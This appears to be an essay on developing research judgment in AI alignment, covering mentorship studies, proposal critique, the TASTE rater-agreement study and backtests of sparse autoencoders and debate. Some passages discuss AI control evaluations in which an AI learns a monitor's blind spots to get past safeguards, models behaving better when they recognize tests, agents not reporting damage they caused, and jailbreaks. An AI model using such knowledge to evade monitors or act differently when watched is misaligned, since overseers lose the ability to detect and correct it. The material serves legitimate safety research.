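Students of strong researchers do better, as we would expect if judgment can be passed on. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that 48 of 92 Nobel laureates in the United States had worked under older laureates as students or junior colleagues. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi used records of nearly 40,000 scientists to compare people whose mentors later won prizes with similar people whose mentors had similar records but won none. Those whose mentors later won prizes were two to four times as likely to earn distinctions such as a major prize or membership of the National Academy of Sciences.

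Selection could produce much of this difference. Suppose 10% of exceptional students and 1% of the rest eventually win a prize, whoever teaches them. If 60% of a famous mentor's students are exceptional, 6.4% of that mentor's students will win. If 20% of another mentor's students are exceptional, 2.8% will. The famous mentor's students are 2.3 times as likely to win, even though neither mentor taught their students anything. Matching students on their records removes only the differences that appear in those records, but mentors often choose people for qualities they notice in conversation. Mentors also provide funding, introductions and recommendations, none of which improves judgment.

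Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi also found that the most successful protégés worked on original topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. This fits the idea that good mentors pass on a way of working, though the most able students may simply be the most independent.

### Using a mentor's reasons without copying the errors

Szegedy blamed mentors' criticism for most of his errors and reported that most of his best work began as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov, also quoted in *Research Taste Exercises*, advises students not to listen to established researchers, who have their own agendas, but admits that the same reasoning could be used to reject his advice.

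A hypothetical example illustrates Olah's warning about survivorship. Suppose 100 researchers pursue ideas that their mentors rejected, and 10 succeed. All 10 can truthfully say that their mentors were wrong about their ideas, even though the mentors were right about the other 90.

Mentors who are right about 90% of the ideas they reject can still give bad advice. Suppose 10 of 100 rejected ideas would succeed and each success is worth 20 points, while the ideas mentors approve succeed 40% of the time and are worth 3 points when they do. The rejected ideas are then worth 2 points on average and the approved ones 1.2. Mentors who reject whatever will probably fail can therefore steer people away from the most valuable work. A researcher should ask them both how likely an idea is to work and how much it would matter if it did.

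Olah expects that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive. He also warns students against changing their interests to fit what an advisor will accept, since this tends to produce compromises and deprives them of a chance to build taste. Instead, they can move to a group that shares their interests, or adopt the group's interests for a while and try to choose well within them.

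The safest part of a mentor's advice to adopt is a reason that the researcher can test. For example, "The model will memorize your examples" implies that the model will do worse on new kinds of task, which she may be able to check in a day, whereas "That won't work" gives her nothing to check. If the mentor is right, she has learned a warning sign and seen it correctly predict one failure. If he is wrong, she can keep her idea and record that the warning was wrong in this case.

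After 30 such notes, she can see where his advice is reliable. Suppose he was right in 16 of 20 objections to experiments but only 5 of 10 predictions about which topics would attract follow-up work. She has good reason to keep deferring to him on experiments, but 10 cases are too few to show that he is worse at judging topics. She can get a second opinion on topics from someone in a rival group, who is less likely to share his blind spots.

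## Writing proposals and critiquing other people's work

In conversation, a researcher can easily skip the parts of a plan she hasn't worked out, and her mentor can't object to what he hasn't been told. A short written proposal exposes those gaps. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Preetum Nakkiran suggests writing a few pages before committing more than a month to anything, then asking for feedback. The proposal should explain why the question is interesting, why the answer will be valuable and what the researcher expects to find, with any early evidence.

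For practice, it is worth adding the cheapest test of the idea and the result that would end the project.

### A template with one example

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent to admit its mistakes in short chats, and the share it admits rises from 40% to 80%. A researcher wonders whether the agent has also become more honest about long tasks, where people often read only its final summary.

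| Part | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Something with more than one possible answer | Does training on short chats make the agent report more of the damage it causes in long coding tasks? |
| Why it matters | Who would act differently after each answer | If it does, developers can keep using short chats, which are cheap. If not, they need examples from long tasks. |
| Expected result | A number, a probability and the early evidence | 70% chance that reporting rises by less than 20 points. Before training, the agent reported the damage in 8 of 20 long tasks. |
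| Cheapest test | What a few days of work could reveal | Read 50 old transcripts in which the agent damaged a file and did not report it. Did it notice? |
| Result that ends the project | A threshold, set in advance | It noticed in fewer than 10 of the 50. |

Without the last two rows, the researcher might have run weeks of honesty training before finding out that it was the wrong remedy, since an agent that never noticed the damage could not have admitted it. But the agent may notice damage without writing about it, so before stopping she should show it a few of the transcripts and ask what went wrong.

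If she gets the expected 8 reports in 20 tasks at the start, the true rate could be from about 22% to 61%. She needs more tasks before she can detect a rise of 20 percentage points.

The second row is the easiest to fill with empty phrases. Rachel Prudden suggests imagining that another group has already published the paper and asking whether you would be excited to read it. Olah considers this a pretty good test. A stricter test is to write down what the developer would do after each answer. If the developer would do the same thing either way, the project may still satisfy curiosity, but it won't help the developer decide.

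Deciding in advance which result would end a project also guards against continuing it only because of the time already spent. Olah observes that researchers often start on a problem more by circumstance than by choice and then find it hard to leave. Olah suggests that they take a week or two every year or two to list other promising directions and ask which one they would choose if they were starting from scratch.

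A model-written proposal that did badly in a real competition lacked some of these parts. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two such proposals in the first round of selection for Anthropic's research fellowship, without telling the people ranking them that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The last-place proposal was to try many ways of formatting a model's reasoning, to see which made the reasoning a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer. It defined success as finding "several interventions with meaningful faithfulness improvement," but gave no expected size for the improvement and no result that would end the search. It is unclear from the ranking whether these omissions are why it came last.

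### A procedure for critique

Researchers get more practice from critiquing other people's proposals than from writing their own, because they can read several in the time it takes to write one. *TASTE* includes a model-written example good enough to be worth criticizing.

It concerns control evaluations, which test whether safeguards still work when an AI is trying to get around them. In these tests, the attackers usually know the written rules of the safeguards. But an AI that works under the safeguards every day might also notice side effects, such as delays when a monitor is checking its work. The plan is to compare how often attacks succeed when the attacker has:

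- only the rules
- the rules and transcripts of its own earlier sessions
- the rules and the exact settings, such as how suspicious the monitor must be before it raises an alarm

If even the exact settings don't help, the side effects are supposed to be irrelevant in this setting.

1. The critic restates the claim in her own words: "An AI that has worked under the safeguards will get past them more often than one that has only read the rules."
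2. She finds the assumption on which it depends. The conclusion about irrelevance holds only if the exact settings include everything useful that the AI could learn from experience. They may not. A transcript that shows which earlier work the monitor flagged could reveal more about its blind spots than a threshold does.
3. She names a rival explanation. If the transcripts help, the reason may be these flagged examples and not the delays.
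4. She proposes the deciding experiment, which is to compare transcripts without the side effects to transcripts without the monitor's verdicts. The plan already includes removing the side effects one at a time, so only the second half is new.
5. She writes down a score and how confident she is before she sees anyone else's.

She should also sort the faults she finds by how much they matter. *TASTE* told its raters to penalize a proposal that added nothing to a well-known public paper, but not one that was slightly too long for the program or used the wrong model or dataset, since a researcher can easily change these. It also suggested thinking briefly about what good work in the area would look like before scoring anything, which makes raters less likely to take their standard from a well-written proposal.

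In this example, the critic has found a serious gap in the argument, but one extra comparison would fix it. The gap should count against the proposal less than a fault that would require a different project.

### How far experienced researchers agree

*TASTE* is the most detailed record of alignment researchers critiquing the same proposals. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have inspired them, and the team added some and discarded others to reach 45. The model then wrote many new proposals for each question, and the team kept three per question, or 135 in all.

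Four of the ten researchers scored each group of three proposals. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. They also reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each group. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores separately. Baig and colleagues checked a judgment by comparing it with those of the other pair, who had not been part of the discussion.

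| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase the researchers' overall agreement. If it helped, it did so by making their confidence more informative, since strongly confident judgments stood out from the rest afterward. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores did not have this effect, and agreement was only 57%.

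The evidence for this benefit is weak. The rise from 59% to 68% is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. If these were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of 25, but the same proposals and people recur. Agreement rose for all seven researchers who had strongly confident judgments after discussion. But one of them supplied 30 of the 58 judgments in that analysis, and that person's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The others supplied between two and eight each.

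A large difference in scores was a better sign that outsiders would agree. When a strongly confident researcher scored two proposals for the same question at least 2 points apart after discussion, outsiders agreed 83% of the time, though there were only 18 such pairs. For proposals written for different questions, they agreed 79% of the time.

Baig and colleagues built their final test from pairs like these. To stop a few proposals from dominating it, they let none appear more than ten times, which cut 166 pairs to 92. They estimate that researchers agree with the answers 77% of the time. Several details affect how much weight this figure can bear:

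- When the team chose at random which pairs to cut, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%.
- It falls to about 70% without the four most frequent proposals.
- One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers.
- For most pairs, the estimate combines scores from different people. Baig and colleagues also report the more usual measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals. On it agreement was 83%, but it covers just 50 of the 92.

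The 77% therefore applies only to clear cases. A researcher who asks a mentor to rate her ideas should also ask how confident he is in each rating. If he gives one idea a 6 and another a 5, another mentor could easily reverse the order. She can learn more from a difference of several points that he is sure about, but even that is evidence of whether mentors would agree, not of which project would succeed.

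### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. Besides the causes already described (misreadings, different expectations about evidence and different priorities), 9% arose because one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work, 6% came from confusing text, and 5% came from uncertainty about how well the proposals answered the question. The rest had other causes.

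Misreading, confusing text and unfamiliarity with earlier work together account for 32% of the disagreements. These are the easiest to resolve, because the two researchers can reread a paragraph or look up a paper. Restating the claim, as in the first step of the critique, should catch many of the misreadings.

Other disagreements remain even after rereading. In one discussion, two researchers considered a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, leave detectable traces. The first ranked it highest because it was a simple step that later work could build on. The second found it too obvious and preferred another proposal, citing research that found jailbroken models sometimes lie. The first then gave the two proposals the same score but still slightly preferred her original choice, and the second kept the same ranking. They learned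 that they disagreed about how much novelty should count, which they could not have learned from their scores alone.

### Paired discussion as an exercise

Two researchers can copy this method in half an hour. Participants in the study had about 18 minutes to score each group of three proposals and another 12 minutes to discuss them.

1. Each researcher scores the three proposals alone and records a confidence level and the main reason for each score.
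2. They compare scores and discuss only the disagreements, starting with the largest.
3. For each one, they decide whether the cause is a misreading, missing knowledge, a different expectation or a different priority.
4. If it is a different expectation, they look for an experiment that could settle it. If it is a different priority, they write down both views and move on.
5. Each revises the scores and confidence alone. They don't have to agree.
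6. Where possible, a third person who did not hear the discussion scores the same proposals.

The third person matters because partners can persuade each other of a mistake, which raises their agreement without making either a better judge. After 20 or 30 sessions, the researcher can check whether outsiders agree with her more often when she is strongly confident. If they don't, she should stop treating strong confidence as a reason to override other people.

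A commenter on Baig and colleagues' LessWrong post objected that ten minutes per proposal may be too little to form a considered opinion. Researchers choosing a real project could spend an hour on each proposal and look up earlier work, and might then agree more often. In a related comparison without discussion or confidence ratings, raters preferred human-written proposals to model-written ones only about half the time. Baig and colleagues attribute this mostly to noise, because the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time.

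### How the models scored

*TASTE* tested 19 language models on 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%, and the average was 52%. If 19 models had guessed independently, the expected top score would also be about 60%.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. Across the 19 models, though, newer ones were not clearly better. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%. By contrast, Sherburn found that the best model beat human experts at designing experiments when it could see each result before choosing the next experiment.

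The models had two biases that people may share. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. This drove 42% of their explanations when both proposals were written for the same question, and 5% when the questions were different. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so each model judged only about three more pairs correctly on average.

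Showing models examples of the researchers' past scores helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues noticed that models often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked. A student who practices against one mentor's ratings can fall into the same habit.

The comparison with people was not quite even, because the researchers discussed the proposals with a partner and the models did not. After a reader objected, the team accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

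### Whether ratings predict results

Nobody has carried out the *TASTE* proposals to see which were best, but researchers have tried this in natural language processing. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers to write ideas and to rate ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. They rated the model's ideas as more novel.

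For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both sources. Each researcher received one idea at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other researchers reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's early lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

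Random assignment makes it unlikely that the human ideas did better because stronger researchers carried them out. The study is small, and its final measure is still reviewers' opinions. But these reviewers could see what happened when somebody tried the idea, whereas the first group had to imagine it. Reviewers seem to rate proposals partly on qualities that do not always hold up when someone carries out the idea, which is a reason to write down the expected result and the test that would take the least work.

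Reviewers often disagree even about finished papers. In 2014, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them (26%). That was better than chance, but not by much, since two committees that each accepted 22.5% of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.225 × 0.775). When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, its committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and the organizers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were run again.

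Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the 2014 papers by comparing reviewers' scores with later citations. They estimated that about half of the variation in scores was subjective. If that half is unrelated to quality, one reviewer's score can correlate with quality at no more than about 0.71 (√0.5), and the average of three reviewers' scores at no more than 0.87. The real correlations may be far lower. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

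### Finding faults and choosing projects

Training can make people better at finding faults, at least for a while. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 reviewers for a medical journal to a workshop, a self-study package or no training. They then sent everyone papers with nine major errors deliberately inserted. The two trained groups found about three errors on average, compared with 2.1 in the untrained group. Six months later, the advantage was no longer apparent.

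The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Between 84% and 92% of them did, depending on the kind of training, compared with 76% of the untrained reviewers. This was reasonable, because every paper had serious errors. But because the trial included no good papers, we cannot tell whether training helped reviewers recognize one or just made them more likely to reject anything.

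In a later randomized trial, reported in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (2012), Houry, Green and Callaham paired new reviewers for another medical journal with experienced ones and found no improvement in the quality of their reviews. Neither trial involved research proposals or gave reviewers the repeated practice with feedback that a weekly exercise would provide.

Critique rewards fault-finding because faults are easy to check. A partner can confirm within minutes that an experiment lacks a control, but confirming that a question is important takes longer. Almost every proposal also has some fault, so a critic who looks for one will nearly always find one.

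Suppose 10 of 50 proposals are worth carrying out. One critic finds a real flaw in each and rejects them all. Another picks 10, of which 5 turn out to be worthwhile. Both made the right decision on 40 of the 50, so a record of how often each critic was right would not show that only the second found any good projects.

The two skills also seem to be separate in AI models, which did better at designing studies than at choosing questions in Hall and Myers's test. In *TASTE*, the researchers tended to prefer the proposals that models rated as more novel and less tractable. A critic who marked down every plan that looked difficult would often have disagreed with these researchers, although nobody knows whether the difficult plans would have succeeded.

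A researcher can practice choosing between projects by ending each critique with a decision that forces a trade-off. Given three proposals, she divides 12 weeks of work among them and must use all 12. For the proposal that gets the most time, she writes the best reason to do it despite its faults. For the one that gets the least, she writes what it would have to show to deserve more. She might give nine weeks to the proposal with the most faults because they can all be fixed and its question is the only one whose answer would change what a developer does. When she compares notes with a partner, they can then debate how she divided the time as well as flaws such as a missing control.

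## Testing one's judgment against the history of alignment research

When a researcher divides 12 weeks among three proposals, she may never learn whether she chose well, because nobody will carry out most of them. Proposals from 2018 or 2023 have had time to succeed or fail. In a backtest, she judges an old proposal using only what people knew at the time, then looks up what followed. She can get feedback in an afternoon that would normally take years. Nobody seems to have measured whether this improves alignment researchers' decisions, but it seems worth trying because they otherwise get so little feedback on their strategic judgment.

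### The procedure

1. She sets a rule for choosing cases before she looks at any. For example, she takes a workshop program or reading list that is at least three years old and picks every fifth entry, skipping any whose fate she knows.
2. A colleague collects what existed on the publication date, including the work the paper cites and any criticism of similar ideas. The colleague leaves out later comments and revisions.
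3. She gives probabilities for specific events, each with a deadline.
4. She writes down her main reason and the missing evidence she would most like to have.
5. She looks up what happened and scores the forecasts. If nobody could yet say whether an event has happened, she marks it as open.
6. She finds the earliest document that pointed to the real outcome and checks whether it was in her packet.

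These questions suit most agendas:

- Adopted: within three years, will a company report using the method on a model it has released?
- Replicated: within two years, will a group with no shared authors reproduce the main result?
- Abandoned: within three years, will the authors publicly move to other work?
- Superseded: within three years, will another method beat this one at the task it was designed for?

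A researcher without a rule for choosing cases will mostly pick famous ones. Suppose companies later adopted 10 of 100 agendas from 2019, and people still talk about all 10 but only 15 of the others. If she picks from memory, 40% of her cases will be successes, and she will learn to expect far more successes than the actual 10%. She also has to choose from a list made at the time, because anyone listing the most important papers of 2019 in 2025 already knows which ones succeeded. She should still look up the cases she skipped and include them in the base rate.

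The last step shows whether she could have avoided the error. If the clue was in the packet, she missed it or gave it too little weight, but her forecast may have been reasonable if the clue appeared a year later.

### Four meanings of "held up"

An agenda can hold up in some ways and fail in others, so she should score four questions separately:

- Was the central claim true?
- Did people outside the original group use the method?
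- Did it lead to later work?
- Did it reduce the risk from AI?

A false claim can inspire good research, and a method can be widely used without changing the risk. The effect on risk is the hardest to judge because nobody can rerun history without the method. It is easier to answer the narrower question of whether a developer trained, tested or released a model differently because of the work.

Sparse autoencoders and debate illustrate the scoring. Both are famous, so they provide no evidence of how often agendas succeed.

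### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers hoped to understand neural networks by finding what made each neuron activate, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

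A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this folding. It approximates a list of activations *x* as a weighted sum of features from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations that ideally stands for one concept, and each *f* measures how strongly that concept is present. Training pushes most of the *f* values to zero, so only a few features explain each input.

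In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on October 4, 2023, Anthropic rejected the neuron as a natural unit for human understanding and instead applied sparse autoencoders to a small language model. Its announcement of the paper described the next obstacle as engineering rather than science. Outsiders were excited too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* joked that the company claimed to have looked inside an AI "and seen its soul."

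Suppose a researcher who has not followed this work reads the paper and makes five forecasts as of that day:

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs work on frontier models by the end of 2024 | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| A second large lab makes SAEs a main goal by the end of 2024 | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| That lab publicly cuts back by the end of 2025 | 15% | yes | 0.72 |
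| A lab can explain nearly everything a frontier model does by November 30, 2026 | 20% | no | 0.04 |
| Anthropic publishes a case for returning to neurons by the same date | 5% | yes | 0.90 |

Her average is 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% every time. She foresaw that the method would spread but not that people would turn away from it. The comparison is a little unfair, because someone who knows the story tends to write questions about its twists. The colleague who writes the list can make the test fairer by adding plausible twists that never happened.

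Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling SAEs to larger models one of its two main goals. The team saw that SAEs still worked on frontier models. The team also reduced the approximation error, but it did not know how small the error had to be for SAEs to be useful.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq (2024) warned that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's approximation usually made its predictions much worse. The model performed like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that nobody knew how to evaluate SAEs and they could still be useful. If the researcher repeats her backtest from the end of 2024 and includes this exchange in the packet, a 15% probability of a public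 retreat is much harder to defend.

**The 2025 decision.** Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect harmful requests. They compared classifiers built on SAE features with linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activations directly. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to ignore accidental patterns and so handle the new prompts better.

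Instead, the linear probes were nearly perfect. A classifier using one SAE feature could not fit the training data, and one using about 20 features fit it but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe using the SAE's approximation also did worse than one using the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

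The comparison slightly favored the probes, because the team had first used SAEs to find and remove misleading formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues also did not think their result alone justified a change of direction. But other teams had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. The team had wanted SAEs to win, but in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they describe being fooled repeatedly by good results that vanished when they tried harder to find a strong competing method.

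Google DeepMind made research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. Its December 2025 paper, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, blamed "significant tactical errors" for slow progress, chiefly measuring approximation error instead of performance on useful tasks. SAEs had proved good at discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model, but simpler methods usually did better when researchers knew what they were looking for.

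In the post's example, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, partly because the model recognized the tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition by subtracting a pattern of activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The pattern that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

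**The return to neurons.** If the researcher had reached her verdict at the end of 2025, she would probably have recorded that neurons were the wrong unit and that SAEs were a disappointing replacement. Evidence from 2026 supports the second conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test where those features were known.

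The first half is now in doubt. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that the field had misread its original evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one large language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable in a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI. The two figures use different models, tools and definitions, so the difference does not measure progress.

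Cammarata's colleagues published a technical companion in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some individual neurons have unrelated functions.

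Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, though the inputs alone look like a random mixture. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

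In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each word or word fragment if their error may rise by 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of the total. In one family, the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. Nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions to explain one word, even if each is clear. The test of Cammarata's 90% figure is still to come.

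Neurons also have not passed the test that SAEs failed in 2025. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) summarizes the method. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and training rewards the systems according to the verdict. If honest arguments win more often, training should make the systems more honest, even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

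Debate would count as a failure so far if judged only by whether companies had adopted it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes current training as often relying on a simpler method, in which people or AI models rate answers directly, and tests debate as an alternative.

Debate does much better when judged by later work. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a research agenda that grew out of the 2018 paper and related work. The UK government's AI Security Institute made debate one of its alignment team's agendas in 2025, and theorists are still designing rules under which it provably works, as in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

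The central claim is still an open question. According to UK AISI, debate would also need good human input, a guarantee that training explores enough possible arguments, and a solution to "obfuscated arguments," which are so complicated that the honest side cannot find the flaw. Even then, the institute's argument applies only to situations where a single mistake does little harm.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Watching a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028), but AI judges did not benefit. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the p-value was 1.0, so that rise is no evidence of transfer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward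 Stronger Models* found that debate did help AI judges on a different task, deciding whether a stronger model's answer deserved a reward.

In a backtest set in 2018, the answer to whether debate would help weak judges depends on the judge and the task. The most important case can't be tested yet, because the proposal concerns AI systems far more capable than their judges. An earlier study of four oversight games found that debate did best, but oversight succeeded less often in all four as the supervised system became stronger.

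The two agendas compare as follows:

| Question | Sparse autoencoders | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claim true? | In part; the premise about neurons is in dispute | Open; it helps some judges on some tasks |
| Did people use it? | Yes, mainly to explore models | Mostly in research |
| Did it lead to later work? | A great deal, perhaps too much | Yes, both theory and experiments |
| Did it reduce risk? | Little direct evidence | No clear evidence yet |

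### Four more agendas

The histories of other approaches are also uneven. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an attempt to make neurons readable by changing the network's design. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) discusses how well developers can still catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning.

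| Agenda | What held up | What did not, or is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Often part of current training | Ratings are expensive, and people cannot reliably rate what they cannot judge |
| Redesigning networks for readable neurons | The share of neurons with a quick, clear explanation rose from 35% to 60% | Other features may have become harder to find |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | Some methods lower scores on tests of that knowledge | Most methods tested seem to hide the knowledge, not remove it |
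| Monitoring written reasoning | Can reveal misbehavior when models write down what they are thinking | Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning |

The third row shows how much a verdict depends on the test. Someone who checked only whether a model answered fewer dangerous questions would have scored unlearning as a success. In the last row, the claim has become less true as models have changed, so verdicts from 2024 and 2026 could differ and both be correct.

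### Tracking one's untried ideas

A researcher can also backtest her own ideas without carrying them out, by comparing other people's results with her own expectations, as Olah suggests in *Research Taste Exercises*. This works only if she wrote those expectations down beforehand. Each entry in an ideas file can have four lines: the idea, the first experiment, the predicted result with a probability, and what would count as somebody else trying it. The last line matters because a vague idea such as "use SAEs for safety" will match almost anything that succeeds.

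Suppose a researcher predicted in 2023, with 70% confidence, that a classifier built on a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would beat a linear probe on jailbreaks it had not seen. Her reason was that the classifier would ignore accidental patterns. Smith and colleagues tested this in 2025 and the classifier did not beat the probe, so her forecast gets a penalty of 0.49 (0.7 squared). She also learns that she had not considered that the SAE might lose information the classifier needs.

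Twice a year, the researcher searches for attempts at each idea in her file and updates the file, leaving untried ideas unscored. If she records 60 ideas a year and other people eventually try one in ten, she gets six results a year, twice as many as she would get from three projects of her own. She should also ask other groups about failed attempts.

### Where one's community was wrong

Olah also recommends asking how one's own taste and the taste of one's community have been wrong over the last few years. Cammarata, who discussed the exercises with Olah before they appeared, has since offered an example from their joint work. In 2019 they found a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, and they presented it as a case of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it. It was the only such circuit they showed, and Cammarata knows of no other that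 has been published.

A researcher can practice this by picking a belief her colleagues share, finding the original evidence, and counting the independent examples. If there is only one, she can look for a second. She can also ask which topics her field avoids because they look hopeless. Olah quotes the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that people tend to avoid messy fields, although the mess may be an opportunity. The study of individual neurons was one such field in 2023.

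Olah suggests reading the history of science, starting with Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. This extends the same exercise to more cases, with the aim of working out why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. But historians know who turned out to be right, and they write more about the winners. To compensate, a reader can stop before the outcome, write the best case for the losing side, and look for others who ignored the consensus at the time and were wrong.

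### What limits a backtest

Forecasts about past agendas provide fewer independent cases than their number suggests. Ten agendas with five questions each produce 50 forecasts, but the answers within an agenda tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the five questions are worth about 1.7 independent ones (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)), and all 50 are worth about 17. The papers that supply the verdicts can also share authors. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the Google DeepMind test of SAEs and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two negative results are less independent than they look.

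A researcher who works in the field has heard which agendas did well, even if she has never read the papers. She can also tell that an idea survived if its terminology is still in use. To limit this problem, she can choose a subfield she knows little about, write down any outcomes she already suspects, and score those cases separately. Web pages can also contain hints. For example, beside *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, LessWrong displays a prediction market's estimate that the post has a 45% chance of ranking among the top fifty of 2025. A colleague should remove the estimate from the packet, but she can compare her own forecast with it afterwards, at least on whether the post will be influential.

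Verdicts on a research direction can reverse. According to the interviewer Wiblin, Nanda came to believe that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was "probably dead," whereas Cammarata thinks the outlook may be far better than the field feared. Lindsey reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from fully decomposing networks toward work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. That shows what the team now considers urgent, but full decomposition could still prove possible. People also disagree about how to judge interpretability. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging it by performance on tasks selects for whatever improves the numbers, to the detriment of understanding. The researcher should date each verdict, note the standard she used, and reconsider the verdict every year or two.

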